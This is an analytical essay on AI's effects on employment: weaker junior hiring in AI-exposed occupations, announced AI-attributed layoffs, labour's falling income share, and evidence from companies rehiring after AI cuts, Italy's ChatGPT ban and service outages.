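Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of AI eliminating jobs on a large scale.

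Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would have employed 110 young people in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. The actual number was 89, which is 19% fewer. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

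The shortfall among young workers was 15% in July 2025, so it has continued to grow. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that, whatever it is, it is not going away.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, by at least as much in the most exposed. Base pay changed little, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of these jobs.

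Brynjolfsson and colleagues then separated occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation from those where they mostly use it for augmentation, meaning work done together with the AI. Youth employment fell where automation was common but showed no similar decline where augmentation was common, although the pattern for augmentation is less clear in newer Claude data. The link between automation and falling employment weakens steadily with workers' age.

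One possible reason is that beginners mostly bring codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and language models have learned much of it too. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, gained through practice. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap. Several other events affected the American labor market at about the same time, and each should have had its effects on particular people at particular times.

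The table's last column shows how much less youth employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each explanation. The unadjusted gap is 17.9 percentage points.

| Explanation | When hiring should weaken | Who should be affected | Gap after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 until rates ease | All ages, mainly where business depends on borrowing | 17.8 points |
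| Over-hiring during the pandemic | Until employment is back on its earlier path | All ages, mainly in technology | Slightly smaller without technology firms |
| Less favorable tax rules for software development | From 2022 | Software developers of all ages | Almost unchanged without computer occupations |
| Remote work and offshoring | Gradually from 2020 | All ages if jobs move abroad, and mainly beginners if remote work makes them harder to train | 15.2 to 17.3 points |
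| Disrupted education during the pandemic | As the affected students start work | Young people, mainly graduates | 9.1 points |

Interest rates explain the gap poorly. It kept widening long after rates had peaked, and exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to rates than other occupations, such as those in construction. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

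A correction after over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022, they were back at their 2018 and 2019 position. A correction should have stopped there, but they lost about another 17 points.

Still, the decline began before ChatGPT's release, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also argues. Whatever hurt these occupations in 2021 and 2022 may have kept hurting them afterward.

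A tax rule that took effect in 2022 made programmers more expensive by stopping companies from immediately deducting the cost of research, including software development. But the rule cannot explain why the gap hardly changes when the analysis leaves out computer occupations.

Offshoring does not easily explain the pattern either, because youth employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home or from another country, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler, however, used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the different data, and neither study has settled it.

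Education is the most serious rival explanation because it fits both the timing and the ages. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9.1 points, and the data are then compatible with no gap. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since jobs that require a degree often use the codified knowledge AI has learned. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to people as old as 30.

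The concentration among young workers is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it appears, because a general hiring slowdown could also produce it. A slowdown hurts people who do not yet have a job, and workers in exposed occupations are more likely to start at 22 or later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

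Differences between states add some further support for AI as a cause. Among young workers in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use relative to their workforce, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. However, states that adopt AI early also differ in other ways. The firms in the ADP data are also anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the firms that cut junior hiring were the ones using AI.

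### Why other studies find little change

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for people and workplaces with different levels of chatbot use. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either. Work had changed to include new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Some chatbot users had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

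The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of American workers in each occupation. If half of all clerks became nurses, the mix would change even though total employment stayed the same. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had started before AI was common at work. With data through March 2026, the Budget Lab found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the Yale researchers still see no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

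These findings and the payroll study are mostly compatible. If a company hires two 40-year-old programmers where it would once have hired two 23-year-olds, the occupational mix stays the same. Young workers also make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If employment of young workers in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been at most 1.2% higher. An effect of that size is hard to see in national figures and is within the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard could not exclude.

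The Danish study could also miss a change that affects all firms. If firms with and without chatbots both hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve, comparing the two groups will show no difference. The study's results also stop two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents came into wide use.

The small number of young workers cannot fully explain why the Danish study differs from the American results, because an earlier version of the study also found no effect in early-career jobs. The firms in the ADP payroll data may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, youth employment in the most exposed occupations grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed at those firms, but only 2.2 points less in the American Community Survey, which covers the whole country. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ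 most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

The ADP sample has few small firms, so some of the entry-level workers missing from it may have found work at employers it does not cover. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The payroll data are therefore good evidence of weaker junior hiring in white-collar industries, but they don't show that the 19% shortfall holds nationwide.

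Two other studies point to less hiring of beginners. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that US companies that adopted AI reduced early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

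Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The 2026 figures for cuts attributed to AI come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), and those for 2025 come from BenefitsPRO (2025).

| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | under 5% |
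| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 28% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI grew partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts fell by 92% after the mass dismissals of 2025. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, about 12% of them would have been attributed to AI.

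The count also varies widely from month to month. It stood at 112,713 at the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), so employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI in August, September and October combined, then more than twice as many in November alone. A few large announcements can produce such a jump, and AI is unlikely to have become so much better at replacing people in a single month.

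Employers' explanations are weak evidence of what AI has done. A company cutting costs because of poor sales may prefer to say that it is automating, which sounds better to investors. Some of the cuts are also only planned. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it may change the plan before then. The November figures are more credible partly because more of the announcements came from outside the technology industry. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were tying AI to long-term plans for how they do their work, as quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

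Even if every attribution were correct, the cuts announced in 2026 would amount to roughly 0.1% of American workers. The wider labor market is weak but shows no wave of layoffs. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, yet unemployment fell to 4%. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last through 2027 and AI to displace more workers after that.

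The layoff count also leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill. The payroll data show firms hiring fewer young people without dismissing more of them, so the count would miss most of the change even if employers always told the truth.

### Labor's share of income

American workers' combined income has fallen below half of gross domestic product for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share at roughly 60%, but they used a different measure, so the gap doesn't mean that workers have lost ten percentage points since their paper came out. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which employees receive $50, self-employed people earn $6 for their labor, and $16 only covers replacing worn-out buildings and machines. In this same economy, labor's share is 50% if it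 includes only employees, 56% if it also includes the self-employed, and 67% if the $16 is then left out of total income.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has another measure of labor's share of income, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9%.

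That fall of about 11 points took 26 years, and ChatGPT was available for less than four of them. If the share had fallen at a steady pace, about 1.5 points of the decline would have come after ChatGPT's release even if AI had no effect. Hyatt (2026), in *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, reports that economists have proposed several causes for the longer decline, including weaker unions, competition from China and earlier technology.

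The decline in labor's share of income may have sped up recently. The share dropped by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, about twice the average annual decline since 2000. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter. A single quarter is too short to establish a new trend, though, and a jump in profits can have many causes.

AI can also lower labor's share without replacing anyone. Suppose workers receive $53 out of every $100, and spending on data centers then adds $1 to the profits of chip companies. Labor's share falls from 53% to 52.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. This effect may so far be larger than the effect of replacing workers, since nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms.

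Economists could tell the two effects apart by comparing industries. If AI is replacing workers, labor's share should fall most in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and professional services. If the investment boom is the cause, labor's share should fall most among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Only the first effect would be the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although high profits at AI suppliers could still give their owners more political influence.

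### Why missing beginners matter more than layoffs

A laid-off expert can return to work, perhaps after some practice, but someone who was never trained would first have to learn the job. Suppose an occupation has 40,000 workers, gains 1,000 beginners a year and takes seven years to learn. In one country, employers lay off 2,000 experienced workers. In another, they lay off nobody but hire 200 fewer beginners a year for ten years. Both countries end up 2,000 workers short.

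If AI becomes too expensive, employers in the first country can rehire many of the people they laid off. Employers in the second have to train new workers, and the first of these will not be ready for seven years. The second country's problem is also harder to notice as it develops, because after one year it is missing only 200 of its 40,000 workers and has laid off no one.

The payroll data look more like the second country. Firms are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations while keeping or adding experienced staff. This may make sense for a single firm, because someone it trains can leave for a competitor. But experienced staff all start as beginners, so if most firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

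But a smaller intake does not have to cause a shortage. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that a bank whose junior staff work faster could employ fewer of them, or keep the same number and have them do more thorough work. AI can also help novices improve quickly. If beginners became experts in four years instead of seven, an occupation could rebuild its workforce sooner. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, however, programmers who had an AI assistant learned less on average.

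Some students also seem to be turning away from exposed occupations. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that enrollment in computer science and information technology has fallen since 2022. This could be anticipatory disinvestment, but the students may just be responding to graduates' trouble finding jobs. A student who chooses nursing instead is also still learning a skill that people need.

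There is little sign of a shortage in pay so far. Starting pay for young people has no clear relationship with AI exposure, so employers do not seem to be competing for a shrinking number of beginners. Starting pay for older people rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. This could be an early sign of a shortage of experienced workers, but the difference is small, and people who stayed in their jobs show the opposite pattern.

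Some employers still want beginners. Youth employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed. IBM has announced plans to hire more entry-level workers. Blumenfeld reports that announced economy-wide US hiring plans were 36% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but that figure does not show how many of the jobs are for graduates.

The next few years will make it clearer whether young people have missed their chance to enter these occupations or are only starting later. Those who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were 25 to 29 by mid-2026. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown about 5 to 7 percentage points less than in the least exposed, depending on which firms the sample includes. That gap should stay small if people who missed out at 23 get in at 27, but if they never do, it should grow and then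 appear among people in their thirties, whom employers would rely on to train the next beginners.

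## What happened when work was taken back or access was cut

Some employers have returned work to people after giving it to AI, and some AI users have lost access overnight. These setbacks can help distinguish a ratchet from ordinary diffusion, although most were brief and companies have described few in detail.

### Four companies that changed course

Klarna, Ford, IBM and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia often come up as companies that replaced people with AI and then wanted people back.

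| Company | Work that went back to people | Timing | AI use afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Some customer service, mainly complex cases | A little over a year after the chatbot's launch | Grew |
| Ford | Part of the search for design faults | Hiring spread over about three years | Continued |
| IBM | Reportedly, some tasks that need empathy or judgment | Unclear | Continued |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 customer service jobs | Within weeks | Continued |

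Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024, as Munis reports in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (2026). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that his cost-cutting had gone too far and that customers should always be able to speak to a person. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), two human agents had started in a pilot that let them log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do. But Klarna hoped such agents would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents who already answered its customers, which would take no work back from the chatbot.

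The chatbot's workload grew after the announcement. Klarna estimated that the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents at the start of 2025 and 853 by the third quarter, and that it had saved the company $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna's estimates could rise just because the company had more customers. A spokesperson later told Fortune that Klarna needed people for complex and sensitive cases and had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people, as Hong reports in *‘AI rebounding’* (2026).

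Klarna's total headcount also kept falling, from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mostly because Klarna stopped replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. (Munis puts the 2022 figure above 7,000, which may date from earlier that year.) Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) describes Klarna as shrinking to 3,400 employees and then starting to rehire for the same roles. If so, its headcount still fell by about 500 after reaching 3,400. Headcount is a poor measure of who answers customers, because it leaves out the contractors' staff.

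Siemiatkowski considers the new agents a success and says customers are extremely satisfied with them, but he also expects to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, according to Customer Experience Dive. About 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. If it hired nobody, its 3,000 employees would become 1,920 in two years, so it could replace roughly half of those who leave and still meet that target. Klarna has found a few experienced people for difficult cases, but it has not returned to its old way of working. It can recruit such people only as long as other employers train beginners on the easy questions that Klarna gives to its chatbot.

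Ford's experience is stronger evidence that a company can recover lost expertise. Ford had come to rely on automated quality-control tools, which may not have been language models. According to Bussewitz's Associated Press article, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (2026), Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because the tools had not worked as well as expected. Hong dates the hiring itself to June, while *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), an unsigned SmarterArticles blog post, spreads it over the three years before the announcement and adds that many of the engineers were former employees. The engineers look for ways a part could fail before it reaches the factory.

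Ford vice president Charles Poon said the company had wrongly assumed that giving AI the design requirements would be enough, according to SmarterArticles. The same post reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even at $200,000 a year each, the 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year, so returning the work to them probably paid for itself. Ford still uses AI, and told the Associated Press that combining AI with its teams' expertise was powerful.

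Ford could do this because people with the right experience were still available. Its total includes engineers promoted from within, so fewer than 350 came from outside. The case is therefore evidence against a ratchet only while such people can still be found. It also supports the prediction that companies lose institutional knowledge when they rely on automation.

The IBM story is less reliable. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to introduce automation and rehired some because its bots could not handle tasks that required empathy or subjective judgment. That number is close to a forecast that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave Bloomberg News in May 2023, when he said AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years. In 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work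 of a couple of hundred human resources employees, and that IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. Hiring salespeople does not return human resources work to people. Without better records of who was rehired and for what work, IBM is weak evidence for either a ratchet or ordinary diffusion.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answers calls. Information Age reported that the bank reversed the decision in August and called it an "error". The bank announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month, so it was not turning away from AI in general. Such a fast reversal was unlikely to be difficult, because employees had no time to lose their skills and few had time to find other work. The case shows that a company can correct a mistake within weeks, but not how a reversal would have gone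 after several years.

### What the surveys of rehiring count

Reversals may be more common than these few cases suggest, because companies often keep them quiet. Bussewitz writes that nobody really knows how frequent they are. Several companies have tried to find out with surveys. Their results may still be right, but each company has a reason to publicize regret, because it sells something that employers might buy if they worried about making bad layoffs. Robert Half is a staffing firm, SHL sells tests of job applicants' and employees' abilities, and Orgvue and Careerminds sell workforce-planning software. Careerminds also helps laid-off employees find new jobs.

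In February 2026, Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Among companies that had made layoffs because of AI, 35.6% had rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half. It is unclear how many of the new hires were the employees who had been laid off. An employer that fills a role with someone new has returned the work to a person, but may still have lost what the previous employee knew.

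Most of the rehiring was quick. Of the organizations, 52.1% rehired within six months, and Careerminds counts "a further 17.8%" that began within three months. If the two groups don't overlap, about 70% acted within half a year. Only 2.1% waited more than a year, but the survey covered people who had made layoffs in the past 12 months, so it would have missed nearly all rehiring that slow.

The cost was modest for many employers, though not for all.

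| Result of cutting the roles and then rehiring | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved | 30.9% |
| The costs and savings were about equal | 42.4% |
| The organization still came out ahead | 26.7% |

Careerminds claims in the heading above these figures that 75% of organizations found the layoffs cost more than they saved. The correct share is 30.9%, though about 73% did not save money overall. For 69% of organizations, reversing course cost no more than they had already saved, as one would expect if delegation is easy to reverse. But Careerminds acknowledges that these sums leave out lost productivity and knowledge. Among respondents, 32.9% said that critical skills had left with the people they laid off, and 28.1% said that the remaining staff could not fill the gap.

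In this case, the skills left the company in a single day, along with the people who had them, and could come back just as quickly if those people returned. A company can therefore lose a lot of skill while the occupation as a whole loses almost none. The models by Lambiotte and by Frigerio and colleagues describe a different kind of loss, in which people stay and their skills fade as they use AI.

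Robert Half found a lower rate in its survey from July 2026. According to Hong, 32% of American hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to restore the same or similar ones. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* gives the result as 3 in 10 employers that eliminated positions after introducing AI and then added them back, which could mean 3 in 10 of all employers. It more likely means 3 in 10 of those that eliminated positions, since Hong and Information Age both describe the group as managers who had cut roles because of AI.

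Respondents' reasons for restoring positions matter more than the exact rate at which they did so. Among those who restored positions, 40% said the work required institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than they had expected. But 39% cited growing demand for their products or services. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason. A company that rehires because business is good has not necessarily found anything wrong with AI, and it may be giving AI more work at the same time.

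Orgvue found a similar rate in September 2025. It surveyed 300 American human resources managers and found that 32% of organizations that had cut jobs expecting savings from AI had rehired staff, according to SmarterArticles. The gap between this figure and the two thirds or more in the Careerminds survey is too large to explain by chance. The two survey companies asked different people about different things, so averaging their results would not produce a better estimate.

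None of these rates shows how many employers tried to restore the jobs they had cut and failed. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs because of AI and 32 rehire. The other 68 may be happy with the AI, or may need fewer people because sales fell, and either would be consistent with ordinary diffusion. But some could have tried to rehire and found nobody suitable, which is what a ratchet would produce. A survey could separate these groups by asking every employer whether it had wanted to restore the roles, how many people applied, and how the new hires' work compared with that of the people it let go.

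### The 19% of workers whom employers asked back

SHL calls it "AI rebounding" when an employer replaces an employee with AI and later wants that person back. For SHL's survey, published in October 2026, a research firm questioned 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom online in June and July. About 19% of the American respondents and 13% of the British respondents said this had happened to them, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

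The 19.1% is a percentage of all the American respondents, whether or not AI had ever replaced them. Hong's article reports this correctly, but its headline implies that employers asked back nearly 20% of the American workers whom AI had replaced. The combined figure of 16% fits the article's version, since 19.1% of 1,029 people plus 13% of 1,007 people is about 327, or 16% of the whole sample. SHL's result therefore does not show what share of replaced workers are invited to return.

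The figure is hard to believe when read correctly. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1% would be roughly 31 million people. In 2025 and the first 11 months of 2026, American employers announced about 197,000 job cuts that they attributed to AI. That count misses small employers and unannounced cuts, but it would have to miss more than 99% of AI job cuts to be consistent with SHL's figure. Some respondents may have been thinking of a task that moved to AI and back while they kept their jobs. Others may have answered carelessly, as happens in online surveys.

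The survey gives somewhat better evidence of what employers might have to offer to bring people back. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) reports that among the people who said they had been through it, 51% wanted a substantial pay increase, 42% wanted guarantees about job security and 40% wanted to know how their employer would use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return on any terms, although that is about 26 people. These figures show what people wanted, not what they got. The survey recorded invitations to return but didn't check how many people accepted or what they earned afterward. If most former employees would come back for more money, an employer can undo its decision, but it would have to pay them more than before.

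### Where the 55% comes from

Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) is a press release about a survey of 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organizations in February and March 2025. In the survey, 39% of leaders said they had made employees redundant as a result of using AI, and 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. The press release appears to be the source of the claim, found in many articles about AI layoffs, that 55% of employers regret them.

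The description of the 55% figure changed as others repeated it. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* describes a report by the research firm Forrester, which noted that 55% of companies that cut staff in favor of automation regretted it. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* then credits Forrester with finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Leaders who admit wrong decisions may think they should have kept everyone, dismissed different people, or waited longer before dismissing them. In the last two cases, they might still want AI to do the work.

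This difference matters for interpreting a later Careerminds result, in which only 8.4% of respondents would repeat their AI layoffs unchanged. That figure does not show nearly universal regret, because half (50.3%) would make only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut. Just 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, while 66.1% said automation had successfully replaced some of the roles and 21.4% said it had replaced all of them without difficulty.

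### Forecasts of rehiring

People also repeat forecasts as if they were findings. The TNW article's headline states as fact that employers are rehiring people for less pay, but the article relies partly on a forecast from Forrester's *Predictions 2026*. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI and bring the jobs back offshore or at lower wages.

In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles (Gartner, 2026). In October, it predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees AI had replaced, probably at higher cost, according to *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026).

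These forecasts use different measures. If ten companies each lay off 100 people and five later rehire one person each, half the companies have rehired but only 0.5% of the employees have returned. Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, while Forrester expects lower wages, and both could be right about different employers. None of the forecasts can serve as evidence about a ratchet until somebody checks them against what happened.

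Another problem with the rehiring figures is that AI may never have taken over the work. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Across the economy, Gartner (2026) attributes just 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. Nita Chhinzer, who studies management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that companies were making cuts before they had achieved the savings meant to justify them.

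When a company cuts staff because of what it expects AI to do and later rehires, it is correcting a bad forecast. The cut resembles anticipatory disinvestment, except that the employer dismisses people it has already trained. The company loses their skills, but the people who stay may never have relied on AI for the missing work, so their own skills may not have faded.

### How far rehiring counts against a ratchet

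These cases still make gradual disempowerment somewhat less worrying, because they show that companies notice at least some AI failures and can act on them. The worry would be greater if competitive pressure stopped companies from admitting that AI had failed, or if shareholders punished every return to human work. Ford, Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank all reversed course publicly. Even in the surveys that found the fewest reversals, a substantial minority of employers also changed course. Many of these companies acted within months and recovered their costs.

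When a company takes work back from AI, how much that lowers the chance of a ratchet depends on how long the company had delegated the work. The earlier invented example started with a 20% chance that delegation is a ratchet. After only six months, a ratchet would hardly have begun, so the chance that the company takes the work back might be 80% under a ratchet and 90% under ordinary diffusion. Seeing it do so would lower the chance of a ratchet from 20% to about 18%. In the earlier example, a return after AI had lost its advantage lowered the chance to 10%, and a return after five years of heavy use might lower it further.

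Most of the cases also involve tasks that AI never did well. Klarna's chatbot was worse than people at sensitive conversations from the start, and Ford's tools fell short of the company's expectations. In the models of skill loss, the trap requires a period in which AI outperforms people, so an employer that discovers early that AI is a poor substitute avoids it. For that employer, the benefit of AI was always below the return threshold, but it took time to find out.

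Going back to human work is also easier for one company than for a whole industry. If one bank replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot, other banks still employ and train people for that work, and former employees who join those banks keep practicing. The first bank can recruit from them if the chatbot works poorly. If every bank had replaced its staff at the same time, nobody would have kept practicing, and the banks would compete for the same few experienced people. Companies that reversed course up to 2026 could mostly hire from a labor market in which human work was still normal.

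Lower pay has opposite implications for the two parts of the hypothesis. If an employer can restore a function with cheaper workers abroad, returning to human work is easy, so there is less reason to suspect a ratchet. But the people who lost their jobs do not regain their income. When a call center moves from Ohio to AI and then to Manila, the Ohio employees still have less bargaining power than before. Higher pay for returning employees would make going back more expensive for the company but give more bargaining power to the people whose skills it needs.

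Some of the returning jobs differ from the ones that were cut. In the Careerminds survey, 54.6% of respondents said that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected, and Gartner expects the new positions to have different titles. If an employer rehires a claims handler to check claims that AI has settled, its headcount recovers, but AI still settles the claims. None of the rehiring surveys measured how many errors people rehired to check AI's work catch.

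### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Employers mostly take back tasks that AI does badly. A ban avoids this selection problem because it removes AI from everyone at once, including people for whom it was working well. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study programmers. They compiled the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Comparing the change in Italy with the change elsewhere removed the effect of anything that happened across Europe at the same time. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the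 ban, then recovered.

The recovery looks like good evidence for ordinary diffusion, since programmers who depended on ChatGPT should have needed more than two days to relearn their work, but some may have recovered because they regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet restrictions, such as Tor. Part of the initial drop could come from time spent looking for a way around the ban rather than from difficulty with programming.

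Their second study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates the result. It uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and examines the quality of their code as well as the amount. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The beginners who improved were evidently not dependent on ChatGPT. Perhaps they had been losing time on its poor answers, while experienced programmers knew which routine work they could safely hand over.

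ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy banned it, so programmers had recently done all their work without it. They used it mainly for explanations and short pieces of code. A similar ban in late 2026 would be a much harder test, because some people now give agents tasks that would take an experienced programmer more than a day. The Italian data show that a large group of professionals coped with suddenly losing access soon after they began using AI. The data are a useful baseline for a later ban, but can't show how much dependence has grown since then.

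### Outages and changes of supplier

Outages are more frequent than bans and keep happening as people use AI more, so comparing them over the years could show whether people are becoming more dependent on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading declined during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Investors had evidently been using ChatGPT to interpret that news. But they could wait for the service to return, so the decline does not show that they were unable to read a company's announcement themselves.

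Researchers could learn more from outages by studying tasks with deadlines. If a law firm's AI system fails at noon and a filing is due at five, the lawyers cannot wait for the system to come back. Researchers could measure unaided performance by comparing the quality of that filing with similar ones made during outages in earlier years. A few hours would still be too short to show whether people recover with practice.

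In 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. An agency could comply by moving the work to another company's model, without returning any of it to people. The move might be expensive if staff had to rewrite instructions and test the new system, but that expense would show how much the agency depended on Anthropic, not how much it depended on AI. Such an order tests whether people can manage without AI only if the agency has no model to use until the replacement is ready, or if no other model is allowed to do the job.
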